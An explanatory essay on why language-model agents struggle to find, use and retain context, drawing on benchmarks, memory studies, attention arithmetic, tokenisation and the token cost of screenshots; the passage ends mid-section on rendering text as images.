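# Why language models are inefficient at gathering and retaining context, and whether the limit is engineering or design

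## What gathering, using and keeping context mean

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing in training. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which request a file or a web search, read the result, choose a next step and repeat. A model's context is the information it has for a particular task beyond what it learned in training. Models often do a task well once they have the right context, but they can be slow to find it, reading it costs money each time, and most of it is lost when the session ends. Researchers disagree about whether better engineering will fix these problems or whether they follow from how the systems work.

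Suppose a company's billing team takes on an experienced engineer and an agent built on a strong model on the same day, and gives them the same complaint to investigate: some customers get two payment reminders. The agent opens three hundred files before lunch and traces the fault to a job that runs twice whenever a server restarts. The engineer opens about twenty files and is still looking by evening. But over lunch a colleague tells the engineer that one large customer keeps two accounts on purpose, because two of its subsidiaries are suing each other. By the end of the day the agent has found more and understands the fault better, but the engineer knows a fact that no search of the files would have found, because nobody had written it down.

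On the twentieth day their manager asks both of them to merge duplicate accounts. The engineer has forgotten most of the file names and line numbers, but remembers the lawsuit, why the team rejected the obvious merging script in the second week, and whom to ask about the rest. The agent starts a new session, in which it can open the repaired code and a page of notes listing what changed in earlier sessions. The notes omit the reason for rejecting the script because it looked like a detail at the time. So the agent writes the same script again, and the script merges the two accounts that had to stay separate.

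People who build agents use much the same picture. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* quotes the AI company Anthropic, which compares the work of such agents to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. When OpenAI (2026) launched a platform for workplace agents, it said "AI coworkers" need onboarding, institutional knowledge, feedback and permissions, much as human employees do.

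*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on something close to this. Agents play trainees in a simulated company, where the clues they need (a manual, a password, a spoken instruction) are in files or held by simulated colleagues. After the first day, each agent receives feedback on the steps it missed and writes itself lessons. On the second day, it faces the same kinds of task with different details. The lessons didn't help overall. GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33, with small gains on hard tasks and larger losses on easy ones. Both models are old, so we can't infer from these scores how current models would do. Fu and colleagues' explanation is more likely to still apply. They found that the agent wrote its lesson about the step it had missed, then missed a different step the next day.

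### Where a model can hold information

Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of words or, for models that accept images, patches of an image. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens available to a model when it produces output. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process in one call. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, long since superseded, could process about two million tokens, or about 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer.

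Weights, unlike context, are numbers set by training. They fix how strongly each unit of the network influences the others, and together they determine what the model does with any input. Developers normally freeze them on release, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last month, it is reading from a separate database.

A language model can pick up a rule, a fact or a skill from its input even when its weights are frozen. For example, a model shown five invoices coded in a firm's private scheme will probably code a sixth correctly. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. Because the weights don't change, the model loses what it learned this way when the examples leave the context window.

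The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its history and runs its actions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the core of the harness as a loop that calls the model and routes its tool requests to whatever carries them out. The harness also determines what happens when the history outgrows the window. One common method is compaction, which replaces the history with a short summary that the model continues from. The harness therefore provides much of what users call a model's memory.

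That leaves three places to put a piece of information:

- In the window, where the model can use it at once, for as long as it stays there.
- In files or databases outside the model, which last indefinitely but help only if something finds the right entry and puts it back in the window.
- In the weights, where it needs no looking up, though changing weights is expensive and can damage earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting).

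*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, counts the model's internal working state as a fourth. This state includes the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute earlier tokens. For most purposes the working state can be grouped with the window, since it is ordinarily computed from the text there.

The outside store matters because some of the knowledge a job requires, such as private records and internal tools, never appears in training data. This observation is the starting point of *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 day-long tasks for agents. The lawsuit in the billing case is knowledge of this kind, and it was even harder to discover because it wasn't in the files either.

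### Three stages and one score

Context acquisition is finding the information a task needs and getting it into the model's input. In-context performance, or use, is how well the model does the task when the information is already there. Retention is keeping the information usable for later steps, sessions or tasks, so a saved note that no search ever finds does not count as retained.

Most tests report a single success rate, and a single rate hides which stage failed. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent must find a fact on Monday and apply it on Thursday. It finds the fact 60% of the time. When it has found the fact, it still has it on Thursday 70% of the time, and when it still has it, it uses it correctly 90% of the time. If every stage is necessary, the success rate is

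0.60 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.378,

or about 38%. Out of a hundred tasks, the agent never finds the fact in 40, loses it in 18 and misuses it in about 4. Someone who saw only the 38% might well conclude that the model is not clever enough and wait for a better one. But perfect use of the fact would raise the score only to 42%, whereas perfect search would raise it to 63%.

If the agent is given the fact on Thursday, when it needs it, it no longer has to find or keep the fact, and its score rises from 38% to 90%. A second agent that finds the fact 90% of the time but uses it correctly only 60% of the time would also start at 38% but reach just 60% with the same help, so the two agents' scores differ only once they are given the fact.

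Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, ran nearly this comparison on real agents. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records that a real firm donated, and set eight tasks based on events there. In half the runs, the agent could open the hundreds of files that an employee in the relevant job could see. In the other half, it got only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine. The agents (running Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol) read the evidence they needed 90.4% of the time with the hand-picked files and 72.8% of the time with the full set. The share of marking criteria they met fell from 76.7% to 68.0%. Once an agent had found the evidence, scores were almost the same in both conditions (82.7% and 84.2%), so the difference in finding evidence accounts for the whole difference in score.

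The study covered only eight tasks at one company, and the 95% interval for the drop in score runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points. The multiplication also doesn't always hold. Agents with the full set of files met about 23% of the criteria even when they had not read the listed evidence, presumably because they found the answer another way or guessed well. On one task, contrary to the overall result, agents scored 13 points lower with the hand-picked files, though they found the evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records needed to understand the evidence. Giving agents the evidence is a clean test only if they can understand it without other records.

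A test that gives the model a missing fact can also easily change something else, and then the gain doesn't measure search alone. Fu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on hard trainee tasks from 0.24 to 0.83 by giving it hints, but the hints also simplified the planning, so some of the gain came from making the information easier to use. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports a rise from 59.5% to 87.5% when the evidence was supplied, but that test also changed the model that read the evidence.

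Sometimes a model fails to use context it already has. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long records, supplied a perfect map of which facts depended on which, and the best systems still correctly answered only 41.2% of counterfactual questions and 33.3% of questions about constraints on time. Using context involves both extracting a fact from the input and applying it. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an assistant has a record of a user's pollen allergy but recommends a spring picnic in an open field. The search may have failed to retrieve the allergy. If the assistant still recommends the picnic when the relevant part of the old conversation is placed in its input, the search was not the only problem. If it then stops recommending the picnic when told plainly that the user has a pollen allergy, it had failed to extract that fact from the surrounding conversation. If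 it recommends the picnic even then, it had the fact and didn't apply it.

Retention can be divided into steps in the same way. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) followed agents with frozen weights over 50 to 200 sessions and reran their failures with parts of the memory replaced by perfect versions. They first gave the agent a faultless search over its own stored notes; any gain points to bad retrieval. Then they gave it the original passages instead; any further gain points to something missing from the notes. They counted the remaining errors as failures of use. The diagnosis matters because the same wrong answer can call for different repairs. With one recent model, a memory that was repeatedly rewritten as a summary had lost 56% of the facts by the fiftieth session. A memory that stored the raw history and searched it had lost none, but accuracy on those facts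 still dropped by 37 points as similar entries piled up and crowded out the right one, a problem that a better summariser would not fix.

The stages also depend on one another more than the arithmetic accounts for. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes that the least reliable step limits the whole process, so improving an earlier step may not help. For example, storing more can make each item harder to find. Failing to keep a fact can also mean having to find it again. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) distinguishes facts that an agent can look up again after its summary drops them from facts that depended on the session's history, which no query can recover. An agent that loses the first kind may still finish the task, with repeated searches as the only sign of the loss, while an agent that loses the second kind continues without knowing what it has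 lost.

### Two forms of the question

The present design is a network with frozen weights, a finite window, and a harness that fetches and stores text. If the weakness is an implementation problem, better tools, training or hardware will remove it within that design. A deeper limitation would persist however well the design is built, and removing it would take a different design, perhaps a model whose weights keep changing as it works. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, made the ability to "build up context" a central issue in this argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.) Patel thinks this ability, more than raw intelligence, makes people useful at work, and that current models lack it.

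Some apparent limits have already turned out to be the first sort of problem. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so they built resets into the harness. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, which made the resets unnecessary. *EdgeBench* found that the speed at which agents learn from their surroundings within a task doubles roughly every three months. OpenAI says the slow uptake of agents is due to how firms build and run them, not to model intelligence, though it was selling a platform for building and running agents when it said so.

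Other difficulties look harder to engineer away. A summary has to be written before anyone knows what later tasks will require, so it can leave out details they need. This is how the billing agent lost the reason for dropping the script. A harness can preserve those details by keeping the full log outside the context window, as Anthropic's does, but the agent then needs some indication that the log contains something worth looking for.

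The limit may be engineering at some of these three stages and design at others. An agent that fails because nobody connected it to the company's chat archive clearly has an engineering problem. If an agent had the archive, an excellent search tool and a complete log of its own work, and still did its hundredth audit no better than its first, that would be much stronger evidence of a design limit.

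## How well models use information they are given

If missing context is the main thing holding models back, they should do well once they have it. Some of the evidence for this is strong, beginning with memory for exact wording. Psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word of a text is, because people read predictable words faster. Oh and Linzen argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that the newest models predict words too well for this purpose. When a passage appears a second time in a text, a model gives each repeated word a probability near one. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and they don't speed up as much as they would if they remembered the first passage word for word. Human memory for wording fades during reading. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a representation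 of every earlier word in the context window, and these representations don't fade with time.

In-context learning, as with the privately coded invoices, further supports the view that models can use the information they are given well. Hua and Lian's agents also scored highly once they had found the evidence. But recalling a text is easier than working with it, and a model that can recite a rulebook might still break one of its rules.

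### A test that supplies the context

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn something new from a long document and apply it. Experts wrote 500 contexts, each with several tasks, and spent about 20 hours on each context. The material had to be new to the models, since otherwise a good score might only reflect what they had learned in training. The experts invented some of it (one context sets out the legal system of a fictional country, including precedents), altered real material by changing a historical event or a mathematical definition, and took the rest from obscure or very recent documents. To check that the material was new, the team tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 of the tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9% of them.

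| Kind of context | Example | Number of contexts | Tasks GPT-5.1 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Law of an invented country | 190 | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | A new game or programming language | 140 | 23.7% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 100 | 23.8% |
| Data and simulations | Measurements from an experiment | 70 | 18.1% |

Each of the 1,899 tasks has a list of yes-or-no requirements, about 17 on average, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 grades the answers. It agreed with two other models more than 90% of the time, and human checks of 100 answers gave a similar figure.

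When given the contexts, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. Longer reasoning helped a little, with GPT-5.1 rising from 21.2% on its low reasoning setting to 23.7% on its high one.

CL-bench includes everything a task needs in the input, which averages about 10,400 tokens and never goes far beyond 65,000. When models fail its tasks, the cause is therefore poor use of the information they were given rather than a poor search for it.

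In one task, the context is the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants hazardous cargo flown out urgently in gusty wind and asks for a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro identified that the manual contains no such command and correctly refused to use it. But the flight plan it offered instead omitted the airspace request that the manual requires, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

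Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and many answers fell under more than one. GPT-5.1 ignored part of the context in 55.3% of its failures and misapplied it in 61.5%. Weaker models ignored context in up to 66.3% of their failures, but every model misapplied it in between 60% and 66%. Better models seem to take in more of what they read but misapply it about as often.

It is hard to say how bad 23.7% is, because no people took the test. The marking is also strict. One task gives a table of an electron's positions and asks for the angle at which it entered a magnetic field. GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly, and a physics teacher would probably have given it most of the marks. It failed the task because it hadn't given the units of the positions or explained why it assumed the field pointed along one axis.

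### Most requirements met, most tasks failed

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements in their runs but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. All-or-nothing marking, which counts a task as solved only if every requirement is met, tends to produce gaps like this. If each task has 17 requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one, that chance must be 99.4% for the model to solve 90% of the tasks.

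Only some of the failures were the near-misses that Zhong and colleagues describe. Just 281 tasks, about a fifth of all the failures, failed by a single requirement, and the paper's totals imply that the average failed task missed about five.

They also separated requirements about content (what the answer says) from local rules (how the answer must be put together, such as the order of steps or a check to carry out first). Of the single misses, 75.3% broke a local rule. Nearly all the local rules can be traced to the context, but fewer than a quarter can be inferred from the user's question. Suppose page 30 of a manual requires the log to record any gap in the event numbers using an exact phrase. A user who asks for a log of anomalies doesn't mention the phrase, so a model can spot the gap and still write an invalid log.

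Models slip on the facts as well as on formalities. GPT-5.1 met 73.4% of the content requirements, slightly below its 76.7% for local rules. Local rules account for more of the misses partly because there are more of them.

Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for searching, reorganising or double-checking the context, and none raised the score by as much as one point. Scores rose more when the model first listed the context's rules, then answered, checked its answer against the list and corrected it. With this method, GPT-5.1 reached 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. A comparable amount of general self-criticism left GPT-5.1 at 22.7%, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. The lists at least partly covered 94% of the marker's requirements, yet 83% of the requirements that the model still failed were ones it had written on its own list.

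### Why longer inputs are harder

CL-bench scores fall steeply as the context gets longer. Most models solved roughly 25–35% of the tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens, and 5–10% when it was above 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on these longer contexts, solving 16.2%. Length itself doesn't explain the whole drop, because a longer rulebook has more rules to get wrong, and the hardest tasks, those on data and simulations, also have the longest inputs.

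Older studies separated the effect of input length from that of task difficulty by keeping the task the same and adding text. Chroma, a database company, tested 18 models this way in *Context Rot* (2025) and found that accuracy fell as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Those models are out of date, but the way transformers process text gives some reasons to expect the same effect in newer ones.

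A transformer reads by a process called attention. To produce each new token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average. Everything in the window therefore competes for a fixed total. If one relevant token scores higher by *a* than *n* equally irrelevant ones, its weight is

1 / (1 + *n* × e^(−*a*)).

With *a* = 10, the relevant token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others but only 18% among 100,000. To get back to 96%, its advantage would have to rise to about 14.6. This calculation is only an illustration, since real models run many of these averages in parallel in each of many layers and can learn to score more sharply. But it shows how a model that retains every word can still fail to use the right ones because the others crowd them out, much as similar entries crowded out the right one in the stored notes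 that Zhu and colleagues studied.

The problem is worse in real documents, because some of the irrelevant text looks relevant. Last year's refund policy, for example, resembles this year's, so it scores nearly as high and takes a large share of the weight. Chroma found that one such distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further.

How well a model uses information also depends on where it appears in the input. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the start of the input feeds into everything after it, while common ways of encoding position favour the tokens nearest the end. Text in the middle has neither advantage. Liu and colleagues showed this in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) by changing the position of the one useful document among twenty or thirty. GPT-3.5 did best when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle, the model could do worse than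 with no documents at all.

Models also find a passage more easily when the question repeats its words. *NoLiMa* (2025) removed most of this overlap. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house with the city, and it processes the sentence before it reaches the question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The local rules in CL-bench pose a similar problem because nothing in the user's question corresponds to most of them.

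Another reason models struggle to notice that something is missing is that attention can only point to tokens that exist. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with inputs of only about 5,000 tokens. The drone plan failed in a similar way, since it lacked a step and nothing in it marked where that step should have been. This may be partly why a written list of rules helps. The model can check the draft for each rule in turn, which is easier than noticing a gap.

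These effects help explain why a model that reads only selected passages can beat one that reads everything. But on CL-bench, selecting passages by search often worked worse than supplying the full text. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the search left out rules that didn't look relevant to the question.

### How current models do

Context windows are now much longer than any input in CL-bench. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, accepts a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). But a model that accepts a long input doesn't necessarily use it well. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) made this point when it introduced a public ranking of models on long inputs.

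The ten models in the original CL-bench results all date from 2025. *CL-bench Life* (April 2026), from the Tencent and Fudan team, uses everyday material such as messy group chats. The best of ten leading models solved 19.3% of its 405 tasks, and the average was 13.8%.

More recent figures come from other tests, so they can't show how far CL-bench scores have risen. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on AA-AnalystAgent. This test asks for calculations from real spreadsheets and reports, such as what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt must lie between 62.5% and 91%, depending on how consistently it fails the same questions.

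OpenAI also reports results on a legal test that resembles CL-bench in its strictness. The model has to find the relevant facts in several documents and produce work that meets every requirement. Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.2, one of the strongest publicly available models, must have failed more than half the time. Very strong models clearly still fail strictly marked tasks based on supplied documents, though not every error is a failure to use information, because both tests also involve some searching within the files.

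### Training a model to rely on its input

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Information Abundance Paradox* that training models on longer inputs, an obvious remedy if they use long inputs poorly, has a drawback. A model in training can reduce its errors either by storing a regularity in its weights or by learning to read the answer from the input when it is there. The more often the input contains what the model needs, the less training pushes it to store anything in its weights.

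Part of the argument is a short proof. Let *I*(*k*) be the least information about a task that a model's weights must hold to keep its expected error below a given level when it sees *k* tokens. If *m* is larger than *k*, then *I*(*m*) ≤ *I*(*k*), because a model that sees *m* tokens can ignore the extra ones and do what the other model did. The proof shows only that a model with a longer window can store less in its weights, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

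Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the same ten billion tokens of long books, changing only the length of the training window. Scores on language understanding and on factual questions asked without supporting text rose as the window grew to about 2,000 tokens, then fell. The models predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,000 tokens.

In a second experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues gave larger, ready-made models further training on exam questions in fields such as law and health. They put eight documents in front of each question and varied how many came from the right field. Models trained with eight relevant documents did better when the test supplied documents supporting the correct answer, but worse when it supplied none or when the documents supported a wrong answer. The researchers call this "context addiction".

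The largest model trained from scratch in these experiments had 750 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. The tests after that training used no supporting documents, so skill with long inputs could hardly raise the scores. The effect also depends on the task. In toy problems, longer inputs made models more dependent on examples for flipping bits and editing strings, but not for arithmetic on last digits. So the experiments don't show that a million-token window harms a frontier model.

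Users want a model to apply the information they give it, but they also want it not to be misled by bad information. CL-bench rewards the first, since some of its contexts contradict what the model learned in training. For example, a model given an invented legal code should apply that code. But a model that reliably favors a document over its training will also do so when the document is mistaken or someone has planted it.

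### Whether models learn anything new from their input

Some researchers doubt that in-context learning is learning at all. They think the input only selects among skills the model acquired in training. The five coded invoices, for example, would trigger an ability to classify that the model already has. Min and colleagues provided the best-known evidence in 2022, when they gave models example questions paired with randomly chosen answers. On many classification tasks, accuracy hardly fell. The examples still conveyed the format and the type of task, and the models could already do the rest.

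However, a model can pass that test by ignoring the wrong answers. In 2023 Wei and colleagues consistently reversed the labels, so that a glowing review counted as negative. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, but large ones tended to follow the reversed labels. Selecting among stored skills doesn't easily explain this, unless one of those skills is "do the opposite".

Translating a language with almost no written record is a harder test. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave models a grammar book, a word list and sample sentences for Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English, on a scale that measures overlap with a correct translation. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later did about as well as that person. But Aycock and colleagues (2024) found that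 nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar. The models had learned words and patterns that were new to them, mainly by imitating examples.

CL-bench gives models new rules in prose. GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.9% without these contexts to 23.7% with them, a gain that can't come from knowledge it already had. According to Dou and colleagues, the contexts supply new knowledge, but the model relies on reasoning skills it already has. The detailed results fit this account. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks on regulations, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical systems. An invented regulation reads much like a real one and calls for the same kind of reasoning, whereas a new mathematical system may call for steps that a model has practised less. Tasks that required working out a law from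 data were also harder than most, with an average of 11.8%.

So the strong version of the objection looks wrong, at least for large models. A weaker version is more plausible but much harder to test: models learn new facts and rules from the context window but reason about them with old skills. People also bring old skills to new rules, and almost any unfamiliar task can be broken down into familiar steps. The models' old skills don't seem narrow either, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions.

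For much office work, having only the weaker version makes little difference. For example, an agent that knows about the lawsuit can leave two accounts unmerged without learning a new skill. The limitation matters more in work where people improve through months of practice and can't write down most of what they have learned, because there is then no document to put in the context window.

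## What it costs a model to read and to see

By watching, people learn much of what they can't write down. An engineer who sits beside a colleague for a month notices which alerts the colleague ignores and which screen they check before every release. Some writers think language models are bad at gathering context because they can't watch. Bethke (2026), in *Give the Model Eyeballs*, describes a language model as a strong function with a very weak sensor, and estimates that a task is 80% solved once the model can clearly see, measure or hear it. Bethke's company builds tools that give models such senses, and the 80% is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

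Most leading models accept images, but the blog post *We need to give LLMs human-like vision* argues that they lack continuous, selective perception that uses few tokens. A person at a desk sees the screen all the time, looks closely at the part that matters, and forgets most of the rest within seconds. An agent receives separate screenshots, and each one stays in its context window, so token use grows until the window is full. Whether the post is right depends on how models turn text and images into tokens.

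### From letters to tokens

Before a model receives text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. Common strings get their own number, and the tokeniser splits rarer ones. *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* (Long, 2025) shows that when someone asks GPT-4o how many R's are in "strawberry", the model receives the question as eight numbers. One of them, 101830, stands for "strawberry", and it contains no information about how many R's are in the word.

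Developers accept this loss because processing tokens takes much less computation than processing characters. A token covers about four characters on average, so the model handles about a quarter as many items. Attention compares each item with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons falls about sixteenfold.

The tokeniser also discards how a word looks. People easily read "t3xt" as "text", but a model receives the two as unrelated sequences, as *People See Text, But LLM Not* points out. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *A Blind Spot for Large Language Models*, made the same point about the physical form of words in general.

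Models learn a good deal of spelling from training, since people sometimes spell words out in writing. One reader of Long's post got the old GPT-3.5 to count the R's correctly by telling it to write out the letters first. But the model is recalling the letters, and recall is less reliable for rare tokens. Long found that ChatGPT couldn't reverse the fragment "riedenheit", which is easy for anyone who can see the letters. The same reader got GPT-3.5 to reverse it by giving it a list of seven steps.

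Arithmetic used to have the same problem. GPT-3 received 2020 as one token but 2021 as two, "20" and "21", so it had to memorise many sums that a child would work out digit by digit. Developers fixed this by splitting numbers into fixed-length groups of digits, counted from the right, which showed that the problem was in the implementation.

A tool can make up for this kind of loss without changing the model. One line of code can count the R's in "strawberry" because it works on characters, and it returns the answer as a token the model can read. Bethke thinks agents succeeded first in programming because compilers and tests give them prompt, accurate measurements of their work. That is probably part of the reason, but programming also has plentiful training data, and developers can check answers automatically during training.

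### From pixels to patches

An image model cuts a picture into small squares called patches. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a system, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that reads text from images. The system cuts a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. It then merges every sixteen patches into one token, leaving 256 tokens. Each token is a list of numbers, which the language model processes in the same way as text tokens.

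In commercial models, an image's token count depends on its area. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, gives the rate as one token per patch of 28 by 28 pixels. An ordinary screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs 69 columns and 39 rows of patches, or 2,691 tokens. Larger images are scaled down to fit a limit, so a 4K screen uses 4,784 tokens and loses more than half its pixels before the model receives it.

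It is less clear that the patches themselves destroy detail. Long set out to argue that they do, but changed position after a calculation. In Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, with three colours at 8 bits each, holds 4,704 bits. The model represents it with 4,096 numbers, which could hold all of that at less than two bits each. Long instead suspects the training, which mostly teaches a model to tell whether a picture contains a tree, and seldom how one tree differs from another.

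The grid also causes trouble by splitting objects across patches. The characters and objects in an old Pokémon game, for instance, are usually 16 pixels wide, but the patches are 14. Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, tested the effect with printed text. They gave DeepSeek-OCR pictures of longer and longer passages, shuffled so that the model couldn't guess the next sentence. Errors were rare in short passages, but at middle lengths they varied widely between passages of the same length. Moving the picture by a few pixels removed nearly all of these errors, because the letters then fell differently across the patches. With still longer passages, moving the picture didn't help, because the tokens couldn't hold that much text. Small print wasn't the cause, since the model read shorter passages better with letters of the same size.

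Both Anthropic and OpenAI warn that their models may count and locate objects only approximately. A tool that crops and enlarges part of a picture helps with small details, because the same area then gets more tokens. But the model still has to pick the right area to enlarge and the right thing to measure. Another reader of Long's post asked which pixel would show that a Pokémon tree can be cut down. There may be no such pixel, and people don't learn to recognise the trees by checking pixels.

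With video, a model can also miss events that fall between the frames it samples. Gemini models take one frame per second by default, and Google's *Video understanding* warns that they may miss details in fast scenes. At that rate, an error message that appears for 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of being captured. If it falls between two frames, zooming in won't reveal it, although a tool can go back to the original recording if there is one.

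### A million tokens in half an hour

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much experience a context window could hold if an agent recorded its work as screenshots. It assumes 250 tokens per picture and two pictures per second, or 500 tokens per second. A window of one million tokens then lasts

1,000,000 / (250 × 2) = 2,000 seconds,

or about 33 minutes. Ten million tokens last just under six hours, and ten billion last about eight months. The eight months are continuous, so a window that size would hold nearly three years of eight-hour working days.

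The result depends heavily on image resolution. The table applies the current rules from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's *Media resolution* to a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen.

| Model and setting | Tokens per frame | Time to fill one million tokens at two frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's assumption | 250 | 33 minutes |
| Gemini 4, ordinary video | 70 | 2 hours |
| Gemini 4, video with small text | 280 | 30 minutes |
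| Gemini 4, still image for computer use | 2,240 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 173 | 48 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, full detail | 2,448 | 3 minutes |
| Recent Claude models | 2,691 | 3 minutes |

Epoch's figure of 250 tokens is reasonable for video but is about a tenth of what the companies' sharpest settings use for a screen. Epoch itself warns that screens full of text may need more. At GPT-6 Astra's low setting, the screen is reduced to 512 by 288 pixels, and a letter 12 pixels high shrinks to about 3 pixels, too small to read.

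Most office work, however, doesn't require such a high frame rate. If Claude takes a full-detail screenshot every ten seconds, it can work for about an hour before it fills a million-token context window.

Epoch also gives a far lower estimate, which assumes that text is enough. In it, a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000 over six hours at the speed of speech. Epoch rounds the total to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. Eight hours of screenshots at Epoch's rate would come to 14.4 million tokens, 144 times the daily text estimate.

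Two-thirds of the text estimate is the worker's own thoughts, which no camera or log records. An agent doing the job would produce its own thoughts, and they might not be the useful ones. The estimate also leaves out what the worker saw but never put into words, which is the knowledge that watching was supposed to supply.

Reading one screenshot is cheap, but watching a screen continuously is expensive. At Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 5.5 of $4 per million input tokens, a full-detail screenshot costs about one cent, and reading two per second costs about $77 an hour. That covers reading each screenshot once, and keeping it in the context window for later steps costs more. Small models are much cheaper. The programmer Willison (2026) calculated that OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 models could describe 76,000 photos for $52. At that price, reading two frames per second would cost about $5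 an hour.

### The price of an unchanged screen

Suppose nothing on a desktop changes for 30 seconds. At Epoch's rate, the agent receives 60 frames and uses 15,000 tokens on them, enough for about 11,000 words of text. Almost all of those tokens are wasted, and information theory offers a way to measure the waste. An observation that the observer expected with probability *p* carries −log₂(*p*) bits of information. If the observer is 99% sure that the next frame will match the last one, a matching frame carries about 0.0145 bits, and 59 in a row carry less than one bit. A warning that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing carries about ten bits, but the frame that shows it takes the same 250 tokens as a frame in which nothing changed.

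What counts as new depends on what the observer expects. If an upload should have finished a minute ago, a progress bar that hasn't moved is informative. Working out *p* therefore requires predicting what the screen will do next, which is one use for a world model. The formula measures surprise rather than usefulness, so random flicker on a faulty monitor carries many bits even though it is useless to the observer.

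The number of tokens in a text follows its information content a little better than the number in an image does, because tokenisers give common strings a single token and split rare ones into several. The number of image tokens depends only on area, even though much of a picture can be predicted from the rest of it. *Ada-TokenCom* (2026) measured this predictability for a system that builds images from a list of 16,384 possible tokens. Each token takes 14 bits to record without prediction. Models that predicted each token from the earlier ones and a label for the image needed between 8.1 and 11.4 bits per token on average.

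Human eyes see sharply in only a small area, about the width of a thumb at arm's length, which they move roughly three times a second. Vision outside that area is blurred but sensitive to movement, so a change at the edge of view can draw the eye towards it. People also keep very little of each glance, and often fail to notice a large change in a scene if a brief flicker hides the moment it happens. Human vision needs less processing partly because it discards so much information, and a model that copied it would miss things too.

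*We need to give LLMs human-like vision* proposes something similar for models. The first thousand or so tokens of the window would hold the current view, and each new view would overwrite the last. The window would no longer fill up with old pictures, but the model would lose anything it hadn't noted down. Changing the view would also mean recomputing the stored results for the rest of the window, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. The post mentions promising early results but gives no figures.

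### Turning text into pictures

Turning text into images can save tokens, even though images take many tokens, because one image token can hold several words of small print. DeepSeek-OCR reproduced printed pages with about 97% accuracy when the text would have taken up to ten times as many tokens as the image. At twenty times as many, accuracy fell to about 60%.

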